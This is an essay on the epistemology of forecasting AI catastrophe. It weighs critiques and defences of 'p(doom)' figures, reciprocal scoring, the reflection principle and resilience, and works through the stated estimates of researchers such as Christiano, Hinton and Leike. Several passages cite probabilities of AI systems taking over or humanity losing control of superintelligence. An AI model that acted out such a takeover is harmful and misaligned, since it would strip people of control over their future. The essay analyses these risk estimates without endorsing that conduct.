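A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of smaller ones, and physicists can use nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. The tournament's participants explained their forecasts at length in writing, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that these explanations were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

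That leaves judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They give three reasons why a good record elsewhere should not make us trust a forecaster here. The skill may not carry over; for example, we wouldn't believe an accurate election forecaster's prediction that aliens were about to land. The outcome is decades away. And they argue that a tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events barely affects ordinary accuracy scores.

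They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A few elections would reveal a bias shared by election forecasters, but nothing would reveal one shared by people forecasting an AI catastrophe.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

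They support the point about rare events with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure of seeing that in their average scores.

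Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. The two differ only on events whose true probability *P* is below ε. On such an event, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

*P* ln(*P*/ε) + (1 − *P*) ln[(1 − *P*)/(1 − ε)].

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which F and G have the same policy, this is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. Each forecaster's score on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.5, because it depends on what happens. Averaging over *N* forecasts divides this noise by only √*N*, so the *N* needed to detect the advantage grows as 1/ε⁴. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore estimate that it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Their estimate leaves out constant factors, and including them gives about two billion. Under the Brier score the advantage is only about ε³/3, and they estimate that it takes on the order of a trillion forecasts.

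They conclude that a systematic exaggeration of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". But nearly all the noise in their example comes from giving F and G different events. If both forecast the same events, luck affects both equally on most of them, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. Only about 1,100 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%, so 1,100 forecasts could be enough for a tester who asked only about rare events. G would expect 11 of those events to happen, but only 5 or 6 would.

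Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening.

Researchers could test, at least roughly, whether forecasters overestimate the probability of rare events by asking them enough questions about such events. But the test couldn't show whether someone who is reliable about coups and bank failures is also reliable about human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about whether skill carries over from one subject to another is therefore much stronger than their objection about scores.

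They also argue that the infinite penalty for saying 0% gives an uncertain forecaster a reason to report the higher end of her range. This isn't quite right. If she gives 90% of her weight to a risk of 0.1% and 10% to a risk of 10%, she expects the best logarithmic score from reporting the mean, about 1.1%, rather than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that the scoring rule rewards reporting the mean, but suggest that her "true belief" may be closer to the median, 0.1%. She should still use the mean when she bets, as the example of the three urns showed.

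### Scoring people against one another

Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid the long wait to see what happens. The organisers reward each forecaster for predicting the other forecasters' answers rather than the outcome, so they can pay out as soon as all the answers are in, even for questions about extinction.

Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster loses points according to the squared distance between her answer and the median answer of another group. If she thinks the group's members are well informed and will work hard to find the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best estimate of the truth, so she has a reason to think carefully and report what she finds. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring.

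But forecasters are rewarded for predicting one another's answers, which can differ from the truth. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% but expects the others to say 3% does best by answering 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the argument for honesty assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no easier way to guess one another's answers. They doubt the first assumption for AI, because so little evidence bears on the question. The second became less plausible once the tournament published its medians, because a forecaster in a second tournament could start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust it slightly. The answers might then move closer together without anyone having learned anything about AI.

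### Alexander's argument from track records

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, is Scott Alexander's reply to people who say that probabilities for unique events are made up. He imagines Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, telling a client that Joe Biden has a 17% chance of being impeached. The figure is not a frequency from repeated trials, but Alexander thinks it has advantages that 38% lacks. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters, working independently, would arrive at a similar number. The team's estimate rises and falls with the news by amounts that most people find reasonable. And an oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random.

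If a number behaves in all these ways like the chance of an impeachment, Alexander sees no reason to call it anything other than a probability. Anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that judgement without a formal model is worthless. But for AI, the first advantage, calibration, can't be checked on forecasts of extinction. The second, agreement among good forecasters, was absent from the tournament, where two well-qualified groups talked for months and ended up with medians that differed by a factor of eight. An oil trader's mistakes can also average out over hundreds of decisions, whereas humanity can't repeat this century if it is wrong about AI.

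Alexander grants that probabilities about AI deserve less confidence than probabilities about politics, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a tentative opinion. He points out that we know most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more dangerous than a trivial invention. Everyone who weighs such facts ends up somewhere between "this seems crazy" and "this seems quite likely", and a percentage lets other people see where.

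### What a stated number commits someone to

Numbers are especially useful when people disagree. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that people don't understand such figures, since they would call someone an optimist only if their probability were about a thousandth of hers. But if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

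A numerical forecast can also be tracked over time. On 15 December 2021, about 100 forecasters on the website Metaculus together gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% by late January 2022 and rose to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. In the weeks before the invasion, newspaper readers saw headlines saying that Russia probably wouldn't invade and a president calling an invasion a "distinct possibility".

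People who state several probabilities can also discover that their numbers are inconsistent. Suppose Carol gives an AI catastrophe a probability of one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. By the averaging rule from the asteroid section, such an attack could raise her probability of catastrophe to at most 1 in 10,000. If she says she would put it at 1 in 1,000 after an attack, her probability now should be at least 1 in 100,000, ten times her stated figure. Dan gives a catastrophe 10% and the attack 80%, so the attack could raise his probability to at most 12.5%. Because Carol and Dan also disagree about the attack, they can find out long before 2100 which of them is more surprised by events.

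Nobody can avoid such judgements by refusing to give a number. AI Impacts argues that decisions about whether to rush a technology or regulate it are already bets on its benefits and harms. A minister who leaves AI companies alone because catastrophe is "speculative" has in effect judged that the risk is too small to justify acting. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. If the evidence is too thin to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the same evidence could show whether a restriction would raise or lower that risk.

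### The Popperian rejection

Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast together, reject the whole practice. They follow Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them, rather than when they adjust degrees of belief.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani argues, much as von Mises did, that a single event has no objective probability because there is nothing to measure. A good track record doesn't change this. He points out that we could have learned just as much about Alexander's calibration by giving him a pub quiz on history and geography. We can learn from Alexander's record how far to trust his sense of certainty, but nothing about the future.

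Masrani also thinks that people use credences in place of arguments. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote, based on his reading of expert opinion, that AI had roughly a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is 0.00001%. Since neither number comes from data, he says, we learn nothing from the exchange and should have asked both experts for their reasons from the start.

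Masrani thinks it is impossible to forecast events that depend on what people will discover, even with probabilities. He makes an exception for events such as the return of a comet, which people's discoveries don't affect. Predictions about superintelligent AI depend on future discoveries, as Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation did.

A natural objection is that people must act anyway. Alexander imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. No model covers this case, yet the president would alert the army and not the banana plantations, which seems to show that he thinks the visitors are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president needn't weigh any probabilities. He can instead think of options, criticise them, ask his advisers for more criticism and take the option that survives. He would immediately reject alerting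 the banana plantations because it would achieve nothing.

This describes well how people find good options, and Masrani is right that a calculation with fixed options can miss the best one. When a friend was deciding whether to quit his job, for example, Masrani suggested asking about part-time work. But criticism does not always rule out all but one option. If the army's alert might frighten the visitors into attacking, the president has to compare that danger with the danger of being unprepared, and it is hard to see how he could do that without some idea of which is more likely.

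The comparison with a pub quiz also proves less than it seems to. Calibration is a fact about the forecaster, but so is a doctor's accuracy, and patients reasonably use that to decide whether to believe a diagnosis. It is harder to know whether the accuracy holds for the kind of case being judged. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of Masrani and Chugg's podcast, lists this among its topics as "marginal versus conditional guarantees". Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 events and 20 of them happen, so she looks perfectly calibrated. If 90 of the questions were about politics and 10 about AI, all 20 events may have been political. In that case none of the AI events happened, and the probabilities she gave them were too high.

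We can test whether anyone can forecast discoveries by having people try. People have made dated predictions about AI and had them checked, as in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts if the outcomes are clearly defined, because success is evidence of skill at predicting similar milestones. Popper meant his propensities to give probabilities to single events, so he does not clearly support the objection to such probabilities.

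### When a number can justify coercion

Much of this dispute comes from confusing what a probability means with how reliable it is and what a government may do because of it. Masrani and Chugg deny that a 3% chance of extinction has any objective meaning, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% can both be meaningful as credences, even if at least one of them is a very poor guide.

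How much the unreliability of these estimates matters depends on the policy. Suppose, for illustration, that we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, so that extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. A system of safety inspections that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth the money if the risk is above 1 in 80,000, so the experts and the superforecasters could both support it. A long halt to AI development that costs $100 trillion and removes half the risk is worth the money only if the risk is above 2.5%, which lies between the two groups' medians. The decision on a halt therefore depends on a probability that nobody has been able to estimate reliably, and on a guess about how much a halt would help.

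Even a reliable probability estimate would not settle whether the halt was legitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company forbidden to publish its model is entitled to reasons. The median expert's estimate of 3% is not a reason the company can examine, though the arguments behind it might be. This objection concerns what governments owe the people they coerce, so it would apply equally if the experts were right.

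It is less clear that only one side should have to give reasons, as Narayanan and Kapoor think. They want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and would do some good even if it were negligible. A government that adopted only such policies would reject the inspections above, which are useful only if there is a risk to reduce. It would make the same choices as a government that was sure the risk was negligible, so the people exposed to the danger could ask for its reasons too.

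## AI catastrophe as one person's estimate: what further thought would change

Many of the best-known probabilities of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)", are single researchers' estimates. Some researchers add that they would give a different figure on another day or after more thought, so it is unclear what their current figure means. It might be a guess at the credence they would hold after thinking harder.

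### Christiano's list

Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In April 2023 he published a list of probabilities, because people who asked him for the chance of a really bad outcome could mean many different things. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turns the list into diagrams. These are the main entries:

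| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

"Powerful" here means able to make human labour obsolete, and "most" means more than half. The events overlap, since takeovers account for 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death and other causes for the remaining 9. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeovers, the 9 points for mass death from other causes, and 15 points for other lasting mistakes.

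Both 20% and 46% are fair answers to someone who asks for Christiano's p(doom). Earlier in 2023, Scott Alexander had put him at 10–20% in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. A newspaper headline a few days after Christiano's list appeared gave 50%.

Christiano told readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% figure had much to do with his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

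His latest statement contains no number. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he joined OpenAI's board on 9 September 2026 and wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if people build it "without more robust alignment". He added that most people could then die. We can't tell whether his 22% for takeovers has gone up or down, because he did not say how likely he thinks alignment is to improve in time.

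### Hinton's two numbers

In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave two estimates of the existential risk from AI in a single answer. He thought the risk was above 50%, but said he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think it is lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at 10 to 20%.

Later accounts tend to quote only one of the two figures in this answer. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives only the figure above 50%, and Axios only the 10 to 20%. A reader who saw both accounts might think Hinton had changed his mind.

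If Hinton would bet at odds of about 15%, that is his credence, and the higher figure is what he would believe if he ignored other people's opinions. He can reasonably treat those opinions as evidence, since other researchers may have noticed something he missed. But he lowered his figure a lot. If his own view is 50% and he takes the others' view to be 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a weighted average of 15% gives his own view a weight of only 22%.

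Estimates that already include other people's opinions are awkward to combine. Suppose two researchers who have never spoken put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% and 5%. Each then hears the other's number and moves halfway towards it, so both publish 27.5%. Anyone who saw only the published figures would think the two had reached the same answer independently.

### What a range around a personal probability can mean

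Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's project on controlling superintelligent AI in 2023 and now works at Anthropic. Lists of p(doom) figures often give his as 10 to 90%. The range came from an interviewer, who said in an exchange quoted in *If Anyone Builds It* that he had not spent much time working out his own p(doom), but guessed it was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replied that he would probably give the same range.

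Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also used 10% and 90% in 2022, but as the limits of what he found reasonable. He had little sympathy for anyone whose probability of an AI takeover was outside that range. A person can set such limits for everybody and still have a single probability of their own.

One researcher who replied to Christiano put 31% on doom, 36% on a good outcome and 33% on events that fit none of his categories. His p(doom) could be anywhere from 31% to 64%, depending on how much of the 33% belongs to bad outcomes. This leftover category is like the reactor engineers' line for "other" accidents.

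A range can also describe how a person's answers vary from day to day, as Christiano's do. Alexander gave about 33% in 2023 but wrote that he went "back and forth more than I can really justify". A range can instead be an imprecise probability, with no weights on the values inside it.

Leike's interviewer spoke of his p(doom) as a number he had not yet worked out but could with more time. He seems to have meant "10 to 90%" as a forecast of his later opinion. On this reading, the probability is spread over the conclusions he might reach after more thought.

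Such a forecast needs weights before anyone can bet on it. If 90% of the weight is near 10% and the rest near 90%, the average is 18%. With the weights reversed, it is 82%. Leike hinted at his own weights in an interview with 80,000 Hours in August 2023. He said his team's approach was pretty likely to work, and that "the jury is still out" on arguments that alignment is impossible. This suggests that he leans toward the lower half of the range. But he also said the future could go badly even if his team succeeded, for example if somebody else built a misaligned system, or if companies used aligned ones to serve their shareholders at everyone else's expense.

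### The reflection principle

To make this reading exact, let A be the catastrophe, and let K be the credence in A that a person would hold after some specified further work, such as a year of full-time research. She doesn't know K yet, but she can have credences about it. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule that he called the reflection principle, which in this notation is

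C(A | K = *k*) = *k*.

In words, on the supposition that her credence will be 30% after the research, she should be 30% confident now. Her overall credence in A is then

C(A) = Σ C(K = *k*) × C(A | K = *k*) = Σ C(K = *k*) × *k*.

The last sum is the expected value of K, so her credence today equals her expected considered credence.

The asteroid's probability had the same property, but it changed because of new photographs. Here some of the change comes from the person's own thinking, so the formula holds only if she trusts her future judgement. She must also be unsure what follows from things she already knows, as people are with long calculations.

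Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument. Suppose someone's credence in A is 20% today and she is certain it will be 30% next year. She will sell a ticket now for 20 cents that pays $1 if A happens, and buy it back next year for 30 cents. She loses 10 cents whether or not A happens.

The definition of K has to specify how much further work is done. If the work includes waiting until 2100 to see what happens, K can only be 0% or 100%, so everyone who says 20% today must put 80% on K being 0% and 20% on K being 100%. They can differ about K only if the work stops before it shows whether the catastrophe happens.

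### Two people at 20%

Emma and Frank both give an AI catastrophe a probability of 20%. Emma thinks that a year of research would leave her at either 18% or 22%, with equal probability. Frank thinks it would leave him at 2% with probability 0.8 or at 92% with probability 0.2. His average is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 92% = 20%.

They might differ like this if Frank thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to control a very capable system, which experiments could reveal within a year, while Emma thinks it depends on what governments do in the 2040s, which nobody can learn from research now.

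Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a safeguard costing 30 units would prevent it. At 20%, the expected harm without the safeguard is 20 units, so neither Emma nor Frank would buy it today. The research cannot change Emma's decision, because the safeguard is still too expensive at 22%. Frank would buy it if he ended at 92%. His expected loss with the research is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 units, which is 12.4 less than without the research.

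| | Emma | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price today of $1 if a catastrophe happens | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Fair price today of $1 if own credence in a year is above 50% | 0 | 20 cents |
| Standard deviation of considered credence | 2 points | 36 points |
| Value of the research, if the safeguard costs 30 units | 0 | 12.4 units |
| Value of the research, if the safeguard costs 21 units | 0.5 units | 14.2 units |

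The research has this value only if the decision can wait for it. Emma and Frank should make the same choice if they can buy the safeguard only this week.

### Resilience and the A_p distribution

Emma's 20% is much more resilient than Frank's. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure of resilience in the 1970s. List the things a person might learn, find the one that would move her credence furthest, and subtract the size of that move from 1:

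resilience = 1 − max |C(A) − C(A | Eⱼ)|.

If the results in the example are the only possible findings, Emma scores 0.98 and Frank 0.28. The score depends on which findings are included. Skyrms excluded findings that would settle whether A is true, because including them would give both Emma and Frank a score of 0.2.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes described the same difference with a curve in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). He compared a penny toss with the question of whether there was ever life on Mars. Someone might give both heads and past life on Mars a probability of 50%, but a single fossil could raise the probability of life on Mars to nearly 100%, while a few tosses would hardly change the probability of heads.

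To represent this, Jaynes introduced a proposition A_p for each number *p* from 0 to 1. It means roughly that the probability of A is *p* regardless of whatever else one is told:

C(A | A_p and E) = *p* for any other evidence E.

A person spreads her credence over these propositions, and her probability of A is the mean of that curve, as with the coin of unknown bias. The curve has a narrow peak at 50% for the penny, and for Mars it is broad or has most of its weight near 0 and 1.

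Jaynes wanted this to apply to single events too, but it is hard to say what A_p is about. "Any other evidence" can't include the news that A has happened, so E needs a restriction like the one Lewis placed on inadmissible evidence. A penny also has physical properties that could make A_p true, but nobody knows of anything comparable for an AI catastrophe. Considered credence avoids this problem because K is a fact about what a particular person would conclude after particular work. K is also less final than A_p, since a second year of research might change her credence again.

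### How much a probability has to convey

Alexander argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. He imagines a fair coin, a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose outcomes somebody has labelled "heads" and "tails" without saying which is which. The right probability of heads is 50% in all three cases. The number describes how likely heads is relative to tails, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

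Ordinary language works the same way. Vaccines don't cause autism, and as far as anyone knows, neither does drinking monkey blood. Dozens of good studies support the first claim, but people believe the second only because nobody has ever proposed such a link and it would be strange if it existed. Alexander would give both links a probability of 0.001%. He sees no need to add "meta-probabilities", which he thinks are not well defined outside a few toy cases.

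He is right that Emma and Frank can both say "20%" without misleading anyone. But if we ask them how much evidence they have, their distributions for K are more informative than "a lot" or "a little". Similarly, one good study that found a link would hardly move our credence about vaccines, but would move our credence about monkey blood much more. How far a credence would move is well defined outside toy cases if we specify the study, or the year of research.

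Alexander's argument also shows that a common defence of p(doom) figures is incomplete. Axios reports that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Uncertainty alone would not lead anyone to 10% instead of 1% or 50%, so the speaker must also think the evidence favours survival. Low resilience is also no reason to discount the 10% when deciding today. A passenger who gives a crash a 10% probability should refuse to board, whether she has studied the aircraft for years or only glanced at it. If her estimate is not resilient, she also has good reason to ask an engineer before the plane leaves, because the answer could easily change it.

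### Savage's objections

A distribution over a credence is a second-order probability, and Leonard Savage rejected second-order probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His first objection, which he credited to Max Woodbury, was that they reduce to a single number, because the mean of the distribution determines how a person should bet on the event.

Savage was right about bets on A, which is why Emma and Frank agree on the first row of their table. They disagree on the second row, a bet on what their own credences will be in a year. Both give A a probability of 20%, but one values this bet at 0 cents and the other at 20 cents, so the 20% alone can't determine its value. The value of research also depends on the whole distribution. Skyrms defended higher-order degrees of belief along similar lines in 1980.

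The second objection is that if Frank can be unsure of his probability for A, he can also be unsure of his probability of ending at 92%, and so on without end. But if he thinks it equally likely that this second probability should be 0.1 or 0.3, the average is 0.2 and nothing in the table changes. He needs the extra level only if he could learn something about it first, for instance from a two-week pilot study that would show whether the full year was worth paying for. He can stop adding levels once no decision depends on them.

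### When further thought does not settle

The reading also assumes that a person's estimate would settle with more thought. Alexander went back and forth, and a person might keep doing so for life. K would still exist, because she would have some credence after exactly a year of research, but its value might depend mostly on the day the year ended.

Probability theory limits how much a coherent person should expect her credence to change. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if we square each change in her credence *p* and add up the squares, the expected total equals the expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*). For Frank, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 now and will average 0.03 after the research. The fall of 0.13 matches the expected total of his squared changes.

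Because *p*(1 − *p*) is never negative, someone at 50% should expect the squared changes in her probability to total at most 0.25 over her life. A swing from 66% to 33% adds 0.11. If she expects more than two or three such swings, she is either overreacting to evidence or reporting her opinion with a lot of noise. Christiano's daily variation would exceed the limit within about a week, so most of it must be noise, which is also how he described it.

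One of his readers proposed that he treat each day's answer as a random draw and report the average, perhaps with the range he usually covers. This is good advice for estimating what he believes now, but the range doesn't show how far research would move him. Someone could say 20% every morning and still, like Frank, expect to end the year at 2% or 92%.

Large revisions can be reasonable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. The rule that limited the asteroid's rise also applies here, so someone whose estimate is 20% can give herself at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 80%. One such rise is unremarkable, but if half of the people at 20% rose to 80%, their first estimates were probably too low or their later ones too high.

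### When the result depends on the order

Suppose a woman plans to read the ten best arguments for worrying about AI and the ten best against. She can predict that her probability of an AI catastrophe will end at 40% if she reads the arguments for worrying first, and at 10% if she reads them second. She tosses a coin to decide the order.

The reflection principle now fails. If she learns that she will end at 40%, she learns only how the coin will fall, and the coin has nothing to do with AI. Her credence today should be the same whichever way she supposes the coin will fall.

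The order of the evidence would not affect an ideal reasoner's estimate, because Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order. A real person can reduce the effect by specifying the work more carefully. She could read everything twice, in both orders, or ask what she would believe on average over many orders. Both methods make K depend less on the order, though neither is guaranteed to remove its influence entirely.

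### When further thought goes wrong

The philosopher David Christensen objected to the reflection principle in 1991 with the example of a drug that makes people certain they can fly. Someone about to take it knows she will soon be sure she can fly, but this is no reason to believe it now. She would still lose money to a bookmaker who knew about the drug, just like the person who expected to move from 20 to 30%. So the betting argument does not show that our future opinions deserve our trust. Van Fraassen defended the principle by comparing a stated credence to a promise, which a person cannot sincerely make while doubting she will keep it.

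More ordinary influences can have a similar effect. Someone who studies AI risk for a year may spend it among people who are all worried about it, or at a company whose success depends on the risk being low. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leike gave this kind of bias as a reason to have outside experts check his team's work, since it is "so easy to convince yourself that you did a good job".

Frank can allow for this. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the year's research will simply talk him into 92%, whatever the truth is. Otherwise the odds are as before. His probability of ending at 92% is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 28%, and his expected credence in a year is 27%, although his credence now is still 20%. If he does end at 92%, the right credence, by his present lights, is

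(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.20) / 0.28 ≈ 66%.

So a person who distrusts her future self's judgment should still learn from it, but give it less weight. Her present credence is then not the expected value of K.

We could try to keep the simple formula by defining considered credence as the result of thinking *well*. This definition is more useful if we specify the procedure in advance, including the evidence, the critics and the time allowed. People can then test the procedure on questions that are resolved sooner, although success on those may not carry over to AI. If thinking well instead means reaching the truth, K is again 0 or 100%, and the definition no longer distinguishes Emma from Frank.

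### A credence explained by another credence

This reading is circular because it explains Frank's 20% as an average of 2% and 92%, which are also credences and need explaining themselves. If the 92% is a guess at what he would believe after even more thought, the explanation never ends. If it is a fair betting price, or a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis, we could have explained the 20% that way from the start.

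Considered credence can therefore be added to any of the interpretations of probability in the first section, but it cannot replace them. On de Finetti's view, K is the price Frank would find fair after his research. Someone who believes in Keynes's evidential probabilities can regard K as a better estimate of what the evidence supports.

The addition is still useful because it makes a personal probability testable before 2100. If Emma does her year of research and ends at 60%, she was wrong about how resilient her 20% was. One person ending at 92% would not refute Frank's forecast, but if a hundred people shared it and 60 of them ended at 92%, the forecast was bad. Participants in the 2022 tournament hardly changed their estimates after months of discussion. Either their credences were resilient, or the discussion was a poor substitute for the research that would have changed them.

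### Which catastrophe, by when

In 1662 John Graunt used London's parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this figure, which anyone could check against the same records, with p(doom). Critics also complain that the term leaves open what counts as doom, by what date, and what people are assumed to do about it. Defining the term more precisely can fix much of this vagueness, but there would still be no records to check the estimate against.

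The outcomes people estimate differ widely. A list of expert estimates compiled by AI Impacts includes two from Toby Ord in 2020. He gave 10% to an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% to humanity losing control of its future *if* something more intelligent than us is created this century. The two figures are consistent if the chance of creating such a thing is about 50%. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9%. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom), whereas in Christiano's list even the deaths of most people make up less than half of the 46%.

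Converting two estimates to the same time period can reverse their order. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% in 2024 for "an undefined time period". If Mostaque meant a century and the risk were constant, his estimate would be about 7% per decade. If Hubinger's risk stayed at 10% per decade, it would reach 65% over a century. A list sorted by the published numbers would still put Mostaque far above Hubinger. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, warns that the estimates on its own list often lack a time horizon.

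Vagueness about the event also affects considered credence. Suppose a woman gives a range of 10 to 30% for doom because she puts 10% on extinction and another 20% on AI taking over while people go on living decent lives. She may be quite sure of both figures and undecided only about whether the second outcome counts as doom. More research on AI would not settle that, because it depends on what she means by the word. She has to define the event before we can use her range to judge what further thought would change.

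### What people are assumed to do

A p(doom) normally averages over what people might do about the danger. Christiano said his figures did, and that his 15% would be about 50% without any effort to prevent a takeover. PauseAI lists a p(doom) of 40% for its founder, Joep Meindertsma, with a note that the 60% chance of survival consists largely of "we can pause". Suppose that 50 of those 60 points are futures with a pause. If Meindertsma became convinced that a pause was impossible, only the other 50 of the 100 points would remain, and his p(doom) would rise from 40% to 40/50, or 80%, even though his view of the technology had not changed.

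If Anyone Builds It objects to single figures for this reason. Some people have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. If everybody mistakes the second group for the first, people may give up on preventing a catastrophe they could have avoided. The book proposes giving a separate probability for each possible response, which is also what Kennedy's advisers needed.

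One contributor to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, would rather ask people which policies they support. He recalls an argument about the value of free speech that made no progress until he described the rules he wanted for social media and found that his opponent agreed with them. This works for policies that both sides can support, such as the safety inspections in the previous section, but people discussing a long halt to AI development will soon be arguing about the probability again.

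Conditional estimates can be vague too. Christiano doubted that "no effort to avoid takeover" described a coherent possibility, because it is hard to separate a government's safety rules from a company's ordinary wish to sell a product that works. A question about a specific policy, such as a treaty limiting the size of training runs, would be easier to answer, and two people who disagreed about it would at least be estimating the same thing.
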